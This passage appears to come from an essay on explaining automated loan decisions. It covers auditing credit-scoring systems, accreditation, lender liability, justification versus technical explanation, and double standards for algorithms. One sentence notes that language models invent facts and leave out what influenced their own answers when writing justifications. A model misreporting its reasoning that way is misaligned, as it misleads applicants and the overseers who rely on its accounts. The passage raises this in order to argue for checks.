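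Targeted tests work only if the auditor knows what to vary. If the check applied only to people with one particular income and number of missed payments, the auditor would have to try all 2,000 combinations in all 1,000 postcodes, or 2 million applications. A computer could do that, but it could not try every combination for a system with hundreds of inputs, so the auditor would need to look inside the system.

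No number of such tests would distinguish System A's formula from System B's table. The results also apply only to the version the auditor tested, so the lender would have to repeat the tests whenever it retrained its model or changed its table.

### Who should run the tests and pay for errors

Lenders have a reason to choose tests that favour them. Bauer and colleagues warn that when several explanations are plausible, a lender can pick one that blames the borrower, or adjust the method so that a proxy for ethnicity seems less important.

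They recommend that regulators accredit independent organisations to examine lenders' systems. Each organisation would write two reports. The consumer's report would give the main factors, realistic counterfactuals and a statement of the explanation's limits, and the supervisor's would give statistics on fairness and stability. The organisations would work in secure facilities so that lenders could protect their trade secrets. An organisation couldn't certify a lender's explanations if it also advised that lender on building models.

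Bauer and colleagues accept that accreditation certificates can become a formality if the tests are weak, and that an organisation with only a few large clients may hesitate to criticise them. They still prefer accreditation to leaving quality to lawsuits, because courts have no stable technical standard for judging explanations. Supervisors could reduce the risk by choosing the test cases themselves and occasionally repeating an audit.

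The lender should bear the cost when an explanation is wrong. It chose the system, it can test its statements much more cheaply than an applicant can, and it saves money by automating. If it tells an applicant that one fewer missed payment would be enough for approval, then refuses her after her record improves, it should at least have to review her application by hand and compensate her for any loss. But it shouldn't have to grant the loan if she couldn't repay it.

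Liability alone would encourage lenders to say as little as possible, so the law must also set minimum contents for every explanation, including the factors used and, where one exists, at least one tested way to change the result. Lenders would probably pass some of the cost of complying on to borrowers, which is a reason to automate routine checks and reserve expensive internal examinations for systems that affect many people.

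### Justifying the decision instead

Górski argues that technical explanations are the wrong thing to offer consumers. Explanation methods were designed to help developers find faults, and lawyers who saw their output in earlier studies weren't sure how to interpret it. A lender that gives an applicant a list of weights can claim that it has complied with the law, but the list doesn't help her respond.

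The argument relies on a distinction between how someone reaches a decision and how they justify it. A judge has to state the facts, cite the law and argue from them to her conclusion. Nobody expects her to describe the firing of her neurons or how her mind wandered during the case. Polish judges often rely on expert witnesses, but they can't justify a ruling just by saying that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should have to meet the same standard.

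To justify its decision to our applicant, the lender might state that she missed 3 payments, that it treats recent missed payments as a sign of risk, and that its rules require a higher income from people with such a record. It would also explain why this is a lawful and reasonable way to assess her. She could dispute any of these points, which she couldn't do with a weight of 5.

Legal tradition supports this more than it supports the technical proposals. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) finds that giving reasons has several functions in law, including improving decisions, supporting due process and strengthening the decision-maker's legitimacy. It argues that technical explanations probably don't serve these functions for ordinary users and could be used to manipulate people.

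A good justification may have nothing to do with the decision. Suppose System C refuses an applicant because of her postcode, although she scores 35. Her file shows 1 missed payment, so a skilled lawyer could plausibly justify the refusal by citing the risks of lending to people who miss payments. The same problem arises with judges, but their reasons are public and another court can review whether they support the ruling, whereas the applicant sees only what the lender sends her.

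Despite the paper's title, Górski proposes keeping technical explanations. The right to an explanation should include both a technical explanation and a justification, with the technical explanation helping staff write the justification. The accuracy requirement still applies, because the justification has to cite the factors that decided the case, and someone has to check that it does.

That check would matter even more if lenders followed another of Górski's suggestions and had language models write the justifications from the applicant's data and the output of explanation methods. Górski recognises that such models invent facts and proposes constraining them with logical rules written by experts. Since language models often leave out what influenced their own answers, a lender should compare every justification they write with tests of its system.

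### Should machines have to explain more than people do?

Górski's comparison with judges raises the question of whether the law should demand more of a machine than of a person. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that the law already tends to do this. They review evidence that human decisions are often far from transparent, and suggest that people hold machines to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how well humans can explain themselves. They use Dennett's intentional stance to argue that a machine's decisions should be justified the way a person's are, with reasons rather than details of internal design.

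Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes a similar bias reported by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. They think people worry more about opaque algorithms than about human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. This fits the experiments in which people confidently gave false reasons for choosing a pair of stockings.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers. The second is that, if this is true, the concern that AI systems should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise is open to doubt even if the first is true. If a loan officer can't tell which facts led her to refuse someone, that may be a reason to check her decisions more carefully rather than to stop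 checking an AI system's.

Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and defend a double standard, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. There are at least two reasons to agree in the case of lending. A single faulty rule in a lender's system can affect every applicant in the country, far more people than a biased loan officer deals with. The system is also much easier to test than a loan officer, because an auditor can run the same application twice with one detail changed.

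However, a stricter standard for machines could make things worse if lenders can avoid it by going back to human decisions. A loan officer who distrusts people from a certain postcode may be harder to catch than System C. The GDPR already creates some incentive to involve humans, since its rules on automated decisions apply only when no human is meaningfully involved.

American credit law avoids this problem by requiring lenders to give the real reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Lawmakers could keep that rule and also require explanations to be tested wherever practical. This requirement would apply mostly to machines, but only because they are easier to test. An auditor can submit the same application to a lender's system under 1,000 different postcodes in an afternoon, whereas a loan officer would notice the repetition.
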